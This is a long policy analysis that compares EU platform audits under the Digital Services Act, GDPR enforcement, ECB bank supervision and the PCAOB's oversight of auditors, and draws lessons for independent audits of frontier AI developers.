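EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook because the Commission was already investigating the platform's compliance with them. EY was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms that advises auditors to withhold judgement in many such cases. The stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert adds that the firms fear legal or professional trouble if their opinion later conflicts with the Commission's decision.

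Article 37 lets an auditor who cannot reach an opinion explain why. But EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, and an auditor can never rule out that someone else has further evidence. Holznagel points out that the DSA has no exception for duties under investigation, and that audits of these duties would be the most useful.

The investigation into Meta shows what the auditors could have checked. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take between 11 and 20 clicks, and in November 2026 Meta made a binding promise to reduce this to two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Users had also been unable to explain why they were appealing against a decision. EY had not judged compliance with the provisions on reporting and appeals, though an auditor could have counted the clicks on a phone in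 an afternoon without the Commission's evidence.

FTI did not follow the guidance and judged X's compliance with its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, even though the Commission had opened a case against X in December 2023. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on these duties. X had claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. X treated this purely as a safeguard and did not examine whether the policy created risks of its own.

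X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, as the DSA allows, and cited the Commission's unfinished investigation among its reasons. It then hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. In the second round, BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation and no negative conclusions on any other duty.

The DSA would have let X replace FTI for being strict, though the sequence of events does not prove that X did so. AliExpress also changed auditors, and Zornetta cites a December 2025 audit of AliExpress by FTI, so FTI's reputation apparently did not drive away all its clients. The ten-year limit addresses auditors who become too comfortable with a client, but it does not protect an auditor who loses the client after one critical report. A minimum term of three or four years would, as long as the platform could not end the contract early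 without the Commission's consent.

### How the cases against platforms began

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA. It fined X €120 million for misleading users with verification badges, leaving essential data out of its public archive of advertisements, and failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission has since fined two online shops, and its fine for AliExpress is the largest so far (Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*).

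| Company | Case opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta (reporting and appeals) | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |

No published audit can have started the Commission's cases against X, AliExpress, Meta or Temu. The first audit reports are from August 2024, after the first three cases had opened, and Temu had still published no audit more than a year after its case began. The Commission mainly found its cases by sending platforms its own requests for information. KPMG counted 58 such requests up to the end of 2025, which led to 15 investigations.

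Audits may have helped once a case was under way. Albert writes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, although an audit can add to the factual background. In X's case, the audit and the Commission's findings partly conflicted. FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, examined X's internal processes and concluded that the company gave researchers the access the law requires. The Commission had already reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary findings, and it later found that X had breached this duty. FTI's nine negative conclusions included some on X's transparency reports, which the fine did not cover, and some on systemic risks, which the Commission was still investigating when it imposed the fine.

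The Commission's case against Temu used evidence that an auditor could also have collected. Its preliminary findings of July 2025 relied partly on test purchases, which showed that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products. In November 2026 it added preliminary findings about Temu's safeguards, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu asked sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products and often did not check the reports it received. Sellers whose shops it closed could continue through other shops on the site. An auditor with access to Temu's records could probably have found these weaknesses within weeks.

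Critics say the Commission is too slow. By late 2026 it had issued preliminary findings of a violation in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies that its decisions have to withstand court challenges and that it wants better services more than fines. Meta's promise supports the second point, since users gain more from a two-click form than from a fine paid into the EU budget. But users had to wait 31 months for it, and most frontier models become obsolete in far less time.

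The DSA makes better use of audits after the Commission has found a violation. A platform that has broken one of its systemic duties must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of the fixes and names the auditor and the method. The Commission decides whether the plan is sufficient, so it can object to a weak auditor in advance. Temu's plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026, also requires an interim assessment within four months (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)).

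### A fee for being supervised

Very large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee meant to cover the estimated cost of supervising them. A service with more users pays more, up to a cap of 0.05 percent of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year. The Commission can therefore hire engineers and investigators without drawing on funds for other EU programmes. The AI Act does not let the AI Office charge providers of general-purpose models a similar fee.

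Meta and TikTok challenged their first supervisory fees, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the decisions that had set them. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, but the DSA required it to use a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court did not question the principle that platforms should pay for their supervision, and it left the fees in place for a limited time so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

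The cap would work badly for frontier AI because a company that makes no profit pays nothing and profitable companies cover the difference, which Meta also complained about. If Larkspur made a profit of $4 billion, it would pay at most $2 million. If it spent all its revenue on computing power, it would pay nothing, even though its models would probably need more supervision. A fee based on revenue or AI development spending would avoid this.

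## Data protection and banking: national or central supervisors

The EU has used both national and central supervisors for companies that operate in many countries. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, a company's main supervisor is the national authority in the country where it has its main European establishment. For the euro area's largest banks, the main supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB). Economists have measured how supervision changed when the ECB took over. The GDPR offers no such before-and-after comparison, but its disputes show how national authorities can correct one another.

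### The authority at the company's address

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a lead authority coordinates complaints that affect people in several member states, as McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains. The Irish Data Protection Commission leads on Meta, TikTok and X because their main establishments are in Ireland. If Larkspur, the invented developer, ran its European business from Dublin, the same authority would lead on how its chatbot handles personal data, while the AI Office would supervise the model.

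The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and cannot reach agreement with the lead authority, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The board then makes a decision that the lead authority must follow in its final ruling.

The other authorities can therefore make a weak decision stricter, but they have to wait for the draft. They cannot themselves act against the company except in urgent or purely local cases.

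### From €50 million to €225 million

Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating WhatsApp, which Meta owns, on 10 December 2018, according to Windows Central's *WhatsApp hit with €225 million fine for violating GDPR privacy laws*. The commission examined whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data and shared it with Meta's other companies. Its draft decision proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other data protection authorities objected to the draft, according to Lewis Silkin's *Record 225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision*.

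The Data Protection Commission referred the dispute to the board on 3 June 2021. On 28 July the board told it to reassess and increase the fine, according to the commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what the commission had proposed. WhatsApp also got three months to comply instead of six.

The board took 55 days, but more than 31 months had passed since the investigation began, so most of the delay came before the dispute reached the board. A central supervisor might not have been faster, since the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act took 19 to 31 months.

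Even the higher fine was less than one day's revenue for Meta, which took in about €296 million a day in 2021, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission fines WhatsApp additional €5.5m over GDPR breach* (2023). By January 2023 the board had made Ireland's Data Protection Commission revise three more decisions on Meta's services, and the commission planned to challenge parts of all three. In one, the board rejected the commission's view that WhatsApp had a valid legal basis for collecting certain data.

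### Ireland's caseload and its defence

Lewis Silkin describes a long-held view in Europe that Ireland is too lenient on data protection. But the Irish commission has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018. In 2025 it imposed €531 million, about 46 percent of the total for all national authorities, which MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* puts at €1.15 billion.

Nearly all of Ireland's 2025 total came from a €530 million penalty on TikTok for transferring European users' data to China. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the other authorities agreed with the decision this time. The report also describes a rise in lawsuits from companies over cross-border inquiries, which suggests the companies don't regard the commission as harmless.

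The size of Ireland's fines is weaker evidence of strict enforcement than it looks. Ireland supervises some of the world's largest technology companies, so even a lenient Irish regulator could issue larger fines than a strict one in a country where few such companies have their headquarters. The total also includes increases that other countries forced on the Irish regulator.

The €4.04 billion is also the total imposed, whether or not it has been collected. Fines go to the Irish treasury only after a court confirms them, so a company that appeals can keep the money for years.

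The commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million that year. At its 2021 rate, Meta earned that much in under two and a half hours. The same staff also handle complaints about Irish hospitals and schools. The commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45 percent from the year before, and 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators. Irish taxpayers fund all of its work, although most of the people it protects from the large platforms live outside Ireland.

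The commission concluded four large inquiries that year. William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* reports that it still had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025, the same number that the firm's *Firm but Fair* gives for the end of 2024. The commission was therefore finishing these inquiries only about as fast as it opened new ones.

### Deadlines from 2027

The EU adopted a regulation in 2025 to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It gives authorities 15 months for a normal investigation and 12 for simpler procedures, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. Complex cases can take up to 12 months more, as Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way* explains. Every country will apply the same test for admitting a complaint, and both complainants and companies will have the right to see and respond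 to preliminary findings.

The lead authority must also share a summary of the key issues early, according to Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement*. This may help more than the deadlines. If the eight authorities that objected in the WhatsApp case had objected to Ireland's approach at the start, Ireland could have changed its investigation before writing its decision.

The rules apply only to enforcement actions opened after 2 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement*. Ireland's existing backlog will therefore stay under the old procedure. The regulation leaves the lead authority in charge and gives it no more investigators. An overstretched authority could meet the deadlines by investigating less.

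### Large banks answer to Frankfurt

Before November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks. The Single Supervisory Mechanism, which the governments created after the financial crisis, then put the largest banks under the European Central Bank (ECB). A bank qualifies if its assets exceed €30 billion or equal at least 20 percent of its home country's GDP. It can also qualify because of its economic importance, its cross-border activity or the public financial assistance it receives. The ECB now supervises more than 100 banks, which hold almost 82 percent of the banking assets in the participating countries (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026, *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*).

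National authorities still do much of the supervision. A joint supervisory team examines each large bank, and its leader must come from outside the country where the bank is headquartered. The leader directs coordinators from the national authorities and, below them, examiners from the ECB, the home country and other euro-area countries where the bank has a significant presence. This keeps people who know the bank on the team but takes the final say away from their national authority.

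| | Data protection | Large euro-area banks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead supervisor | Authority where the company has its main establishment | ECB |
| Role of other countries | Object to drafts and vote on the board | Supply staff to joint teams and sit on the ECB's supervisory board |
| Who pays | National budget, in Ireland's case | The banks |
| Does moving headquarters within the euro area change the supervisor? | Yes | No |

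The banks pay the ECB a yearly fee based on their size and risk. Unlike the platforms' fee under the Digital Services Act, it has no cap linked to profit.

The ECB nevertheless started with too few people. Four months after it took over, two of its supervisory departments asked for 117 more permanent staff, according to an EU audit report cited in *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022). On the teams for some smaller banks, only the leader came from the ECB and the rest were national staff.

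### Two examiners, one bank

Comparing strict and lenient supervisors is difficult because they usually supervise different companies. If central examiners give lower ratings, it may be because their banks are worse. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by using a rule that sent state and federal examiners to the same American banks in turn.

Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners could alternate their examinations of state-licensed banks, normally every 12 or 18 months, and the bank could not choose who came next. Over many banks and years, bad years should coincide equally often with federal and state examinations, so a consistent gap in the ratings would come from the examiners.

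The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 and cover areas such as capital, loan quality and management. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation, so the results are little evidence of how examiners treat banks already in trouble. In a 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues report who changed the ratings between 1996 and 2010.

| Banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
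|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Non-members | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made less profit under federal examiners, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some began adjusting their books in the six months before a federal examination, and an AI developer might similarly tidy its test records before an audit.

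### Why the states were softer

The local economy had the largest effect on the gap between state and federal ratings, which grew by about half when a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation. State examiners may have wanted to protect local jobs and lending, but they were most lenient when banks were most likely to need correction.

States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, also gave ratings closer to the federal ones. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a systematic difference. Hiring more people may therefore do little for a regulator that doesn't also train and keep them.

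In the January 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues named capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but by 2013 they found no support for it. The most lenient states lost the fewest examiners to finance, when they should have lost the most if examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired. The researchers interpret this to mean that financial firms hired the better examiners, and that lenient states had fewer of them.

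### A harsher rating can still be wrong

Suppose 10 of 100 banks will get into serious trouble. A strict examiner downgrades 30 banks and a lenient one downgrades 15, but each catches six of the 10, so the strict examiner's extra downgrades don't identify any more of the banks headed for trouble.

The association of state bank regulators made this objection to the working paper (CSBS 2012). It argued that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct and that examiners often fix problems without a downgrade. It also said that state and federal examiners consult each other so closely that a rating cannot generally be attributed to one or the other. This last argument is less convincing, because consultation should make the ratings more alike, and they still differed.

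The association had an obvious interest in defending its members. State regulators, in turn, complained that two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve System, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the federal examiners were right. States with a larger gap between the two sets of ratings had more bank failures, and a bank with a gap one standard deviation larger was about 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later. But a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so the second test partly checks ratings against other ratings. The economists also accept that the pattern doesn't prove leniency caused the failures, and that a healthy economy needs some risk-taking.

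CSBS had a better argument about the largest banks. Federal agencies supervised the banks that needed the biggest rescues in 2008, and CSBS said those agencies had never classed any of them as a problem. An agency that is strict with small banks can still hesitate to confront a company whose collapse would damage the whole economy.

### What changed when the ECB took over

Haselmann and colleagues tested for accuracy as well as strictness. They studied 43 German banks, 29 of which moved to ECB supervision, and compared how banks in the two groups rated the risk of companies that borrowed from both. Differences in the ratings therefore could not come from differences between borrowers.

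The banks used their own models, which supervisors check, to give each loan a "risk weight". A higher weight means the bank needs more capital. For a €1 million loan with a weight of 50 percent and a capital requirement of 10.5 percent, the bank needs €52,500. After the ECB took over supervision, weights at the banks it supervised rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the other banks. For this loan, that would raise the capital needed to €59,850.

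The increase seems to have corrected an error. Under German supervisors, large banks had assigned risk weights about 8 points lower than small banks assigned to the same borrowers, even though the large banks lost more on these loans. The national supervisors had apparently favoured their biggest banks, and the ECB ended this. Within the ECB's system, banks whose supervisory teams had fewer home-country staff also reported higher risks, which supports the idea that distance made supervisors stricter.

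The ECB treated banks more equally, but it also seemed to know less about each one. The risk models of the banks it supervised became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones among the safer loans, while the models of banks under national supervision improved.

Stricter supervision also had side effects. Banks supervised by the ECB cut lending to the same company by about 10 percent more than other banks did, and risky loans and bonds moved to smaller banks under national supervision. Those banks are easier to close if they fail, but they may be worse at managing the risk. A frontier audit law could similarly push dangerous work to developers just below its threshold.

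Other research broadly agrees. Baum and colleagues, using data from 2010 to 2021, associate ECB supervision with lower risk and slower but steadier loan growth. The abstract of *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking*, by Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, reports less credit for high-risk companies and more for those without overdue loans. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, examines an earlier European capital requirement implemented by national authorities. Banks met it by inflating their reported capital without becoming safer, and the results suggest that national authorities let them.

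### Shopping for a supervisor

A company that can choose its supervisor may choose the most lenient one. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its licence in 2007 and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Its previous regulators had been questioning its property appraisals and some of its riskiest mortgages, according to the official inquiry that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The old and new regulators were all federal, so centralising supervision does not stop companies from seeking a more lenient supervisor if there are several central agencies.

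Agarwal and colleagues also found that more new banks opened in states with relatively lenient examiners. Leniency may have attracted the banks, but states with fast-growing banking industries may also have been lenient because they had trouble training enough examiners.

Countries face a similar temptation to enforce the GDPR leniently, because a country gains jobs and taxes from a company's headquarters while most of the people whose privacy is at stake live elsewhere. A country may hesitate to drive away companies it already has. Many technology companies settled in Dublin years before the GDPR took effect in 2018, for reasons that included tax, so their presence there doesn't prove that they were looking for a lenient privacy regulator.

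The ECB largely removes the incentive to relocate within the euro area for more lenient supervision, since a large bank that moves from Paris to Dublin keeps the same lead supervisor. A bank can still try to stay below the €30 billion asset threshold for direct ECB supervision. The AI Office's exclusive power over models also prevents developers from choosing their supervisor by relocating, as does the Illinois law, which applies wherever the developer is based.

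### When a second supervisor helps

Local supervisors are most useful when the facts differ from place to place or an examiner has to be on site to learn them. Baum and colleagues cite an American study in which banks became more likely to fail after their regulator closed nearby field offices. A frontier AI regulator needs less regional knowledge than a bank examiner, but it needs people who can reach the developers' research offices, most of which are in California.

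A rival supervisor can help when the main one is slow or lenient. Eight authorities got WhatsApp's fine raised, and Baum and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which moving supervision from the national to the city level increased enforcement against banks. CSBS describes a "productive tension" between state and federal examiners, who can each issue a separate report if they disagree.

How the two share the work matters, however. Before the American rotation began, state and federal agencies both supervised a bank in every cycle. When they started taking turns, ratings became more lenient and banks reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks outside the rotation. Alternating saved money, but it left each bank without its stricter examiner for a year or more. The FRONTIER Act would be closer to the older arrangement, since state attorneys general who opted in could act while the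 federal regulator was also supervising.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that Europe set conditions for a more distant supervisor to step in, especially in a crisis or when the bank is large. The ECB can already take over supervision of a smaller bank that is close to failing or threatens financial stability. The European Data Protection Board can order a lead authority to raise a fine in a disputed draft decision, but it cannot take over the authority's unfinished investigation.

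## Company accounts: a public overseer for private auditors

Illinois will let a frontier developer hire and pay its own auditor. American public companies have hired and paid their own financial auditors since the 1930s, and Congress let them continue even after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. But Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the audit firms. It can inspect their work and bar them from auditing public companies.

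The best-known scandal was at Enron, an energy company that hid its debts until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so it risked losing both fees if it disputed the accounts. At the time, audit firms reviewed each other. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen and approved its work, and Andersen published the result about a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

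### Who hires the auditor now

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company still pays for its audit, but its managers no longer choose the auditor. An audit committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its fee and settles its disputes with management. The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial software or sell it certain other services. The committee must approve in advance any service the auditor may still provide, such as tax advice.

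The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. California's legislature removed a similar restriction from its law on AI auditors.

The act requires audit firms to rotate partners but lets the firm stay indefinitely, so a new partner takes over a client the firm still wants to keep. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change audit firms as well, but dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and Congress.

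The audit committee is useful only if its members care about audit quality. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 committee chairs in 2025, and many said they compare their auditor's inspection results with those of other firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. They also valued continuity and a good working relationship, which may make them slow to replace a lenient auditor. Still, having a committee choose the auditor is better than the Illinois rule, under which the managers of Larkspur, the invented developer, could choose their own.

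### How the overseer works

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB also writes the auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules. It can fine a firm, bar an individual auditor or revoke a registration. The Illinois law on frontier developers has no equivalent to any of these functions.

Public companies and stockbrokers must pay a fee to fund the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, set the total at $306 million for 2026. To limit the accounting profession's influence, the law requires that exactly two of the board's five members be certified accountants.

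The PCAOB annually inspects each firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and inspects other firms at least every three years. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 firms and examined parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the firm cannot influence their choice. They read the working papers and question the audit team.

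The public part of the inspection report describes serious deficiencies in individual audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay confidential for 12 months, and the PCAOB publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. *Looking to the Future*, a PCAOB speech on its inspection programme, gives two main reasons why inspections lead firms to improve: firms want to keep these criticisms private, and audit teams work more carefully when an inspector might read their files.

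The same approach could help with frontier models. If Larkspur's auditor found a flaw in how the company protects its model weights, a regulator could give Larkspur a year to fix it and, if the company didn't, publish as much about the flaw as is safe.

### What a deficiency rate measures

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and in an estimated 39 percent in 2024. The rate had risen steeply after the pandemic began, according to the earlier figures in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chair*.

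| Inspection year | All firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (estimate) | 20% |

A serious deficiency means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct, but inspectors usually cannot tell until the auditor does more work, which sometimes confirms the opinion and sometimes reveals an error the company has to correct. Similarly, an auditor who never looked at the test record might certify that Larkspur tested its model, and Larkspur might still have run the test.

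These percentages are also a poor guide to audits in general, because inspectors mostly pick risky audits and concentrate on the hardest parts. Suppose 100 audits are difficult and 900 are simple. If 40 percent of the difficult ones and 5 percent of the simple ones are deficient, the true rate is 8.5 percent. An inspector who reviews 80 difficult audits and 20 simple ones will find about 33 percent deficient. On the other hand, inspectors read only parts of each file and may miss deficiencies in the rest.

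The overall rate also combines very different firms. In 2024 the rate was 20 percent for the Big Four, which audit companies worth about 80 percent of the stock market, and 61 percent for firms that are outside the global networks and that the PCAOB inspects every three years.

### Does inspection change audits?

The PCAOB inspects every firm that audits listed American companies, so researchers have no obvious uninspected group to compare them with. Phillip Lamoreaux found one abroad in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States and use auditors from their own countries. Some governments let American inspectors examine these auditors, but others refused, including China and, for years, several European countries.

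Lamoreaux compared the two groups before and after it became clear which auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors exposed to inspection became more likely to warn that a client might not survive the coming year and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before inspection became possible.

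The before-and-after comparison controls for lasting differences between countries, such as a stricter accounting culture. It can't rule out the effect of another reform made at the same time in the countries that allowed inspections. Auditors might also have issued more warnings because they had become more defensive, but that would not easily explain the change in their clients' earnings.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reached a compatible result for American companies in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). Inspections began to cover different auditors and financial years at different times. After inspections reached a company's audits, its share price reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

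Both studies concern the introduction of outside inspections for auditors, so they don't show how much a further inspection adds. Inspections also don't stop every bad firm. B F Borgers, a Colorado firm, was in the annual inspection programme in 2023, but it stayed open until an SEC case closed it in May 2024 over sham audits used in more than 1,500 company filings.

### A sudden improvement

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8 percent in the 2025 inspections. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each firm and that EY's rate dropped from 28 percent to 5 percent in one year. EY attributes the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

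CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall in the deficiency rate. By the post's calculation, a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14 and 17 percent. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but had said nothing about this larger one.

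The post suggests that firms may have got findings removed. A firm may contest a draft report with the board, then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The board dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks, which is consistent with a dispute. The post describes this as speculation. The selection of audits may also have changed, and easier audits would lower the rate even if auditors and inspectors behaved as before. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts, the firms' objections and any SEC review confidential.

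Other countries did not see the same improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in an international survey of audit regulators, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025. Better audit methods worldwide are therefore a less likely explanation for the improvement, though national inspectors use different standards.

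### The PCAOB's position after 2025

The suspicion arises partly because the PCAOB has lost much of its independence from the government of the day. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC replaced most of the board in early 2026. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY.

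The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget. It cut the 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 percent (SEC (2026)). The PCAOB has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million (Umesh (2026)), about an eighth less than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. It had about 500 people examining audits in December 2025 but plans to reduce that number substantially.

Enforcement fell much faster than the budget. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 audit cases completed in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards, a drop from about four a month to one. Over 98 percent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came from the first 28 cases. Some of the work may move to the SEC, which has set up its own group for auditing violations. One argument for the move, described in National Law Review's *Reading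 Between the Lines* (2026), is that the PCAOB must keep a case secret until it ends, so firms drag out proceedings to delay bad publicity, whereas the SEC has no such restriction.

The PCAOB still has its legal powers and has used some of them. In September 2026 a federal court rejected two anonymous auditors' challenge to the PCAOB's disciplinary proceedings. In November the PCAOB revoked the registrations of 97 firms, the most it has ever revoked at once, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*.

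In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis also argues that inspections should focus on a firm's system of quality control, because a small, non-statistical sample of files reveals too little about the firm. Inspectors would still read individual files, mainly to check how the system works in practice. He cites Andersen, where some people knew the right accounting answer but the firm's system did not ensure that it prevailed.

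*Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a PCAOB speech, supports more attention to quality control but warns that reviews of individual audits may have been the biggest cause of improvement. This caution seems right, because a firm can write an excellent procedure and ignore it under pressure from a client, and inspectors can find that out only from the audit file. The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Without that expert, more would depend on the PCAOB's own smaller staff of inspectors.

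The fee that funds the PCAOB means it does not have to compete with other federal programmes for money, but does not protect it from control by the SEC. An overseer of AI auditors would face the same risk if one department appointed its leaders, set its budget and could overturn its findings.

### China's locked files

Some Chinese companies raise money by listing their shares in New York, and Chinese firms audit them. These firms registered with the PCAOB, but for more than a decade its inspectors could not examine them. Partly to protect state secrets, Chinese law barred auditors from giving working papers to a foreign regulator without the government's permission, which the government withheld.

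The SEC first tried to pressure the auditors. In 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the large accounting networks for refusing to hand over papers about clients under investigation. The affiliates of the Big Four settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. Inspectors still could not enter, because the firms would have broken Chinese law by admitting them.

Congress changed its approach after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, revealed in April 2020 that employees had invented about $310 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed that December, applied the penalty to the companies themselves. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

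On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that allowed it to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and question anyone involved. That autumn, more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland affiliate and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB announced in December that it had obtained full access, which reset the count of consecutive years without access that would lead to delisting. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

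The earlier fines had failed because they fell on audit firms, which could not open their files without the Chinese government's consent. The government itself paid nothing when the SEC fined a firm. Delisting would have hurt more than 200 Chinese companies, together worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and cut others off from American investors. The government had reason to prevent that and the power to do so.

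The threat was also credible because the SEC could enforce a trading ban in New York without Beijing's help, and the law left it little discretion to spare a company once the allowed years had run out. China did not give up everything, though. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for China to open the remaining companies' files, which were probably less sensitive.

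Once the PCAOB had access, it could also punish foreign firms. From 2022 to 2025 it completed 134 cases over audits, 66 of them against firms outside the United States. Foreign auditors still dispute how far its authority extends. In November 2026 three accountants from Southeast Asia sued over its demand that they fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions (Perera 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

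If Larkspur's home government forbade it to admit foreign evaluators, a frontier audit law could likewise close the European market to the company. That would give the home government a reason to negotiate, which fining Larkspur would not, but European customers would lose access to the model.

### The companies that stayed small

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. It also requires the auditor to give an opinion on those controls. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from it.

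The case for the exemption was that much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. In 2003 the SEC predicted that the section would cost an average company $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, large companies reported spending an average of $4.36 million in the first year. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion.

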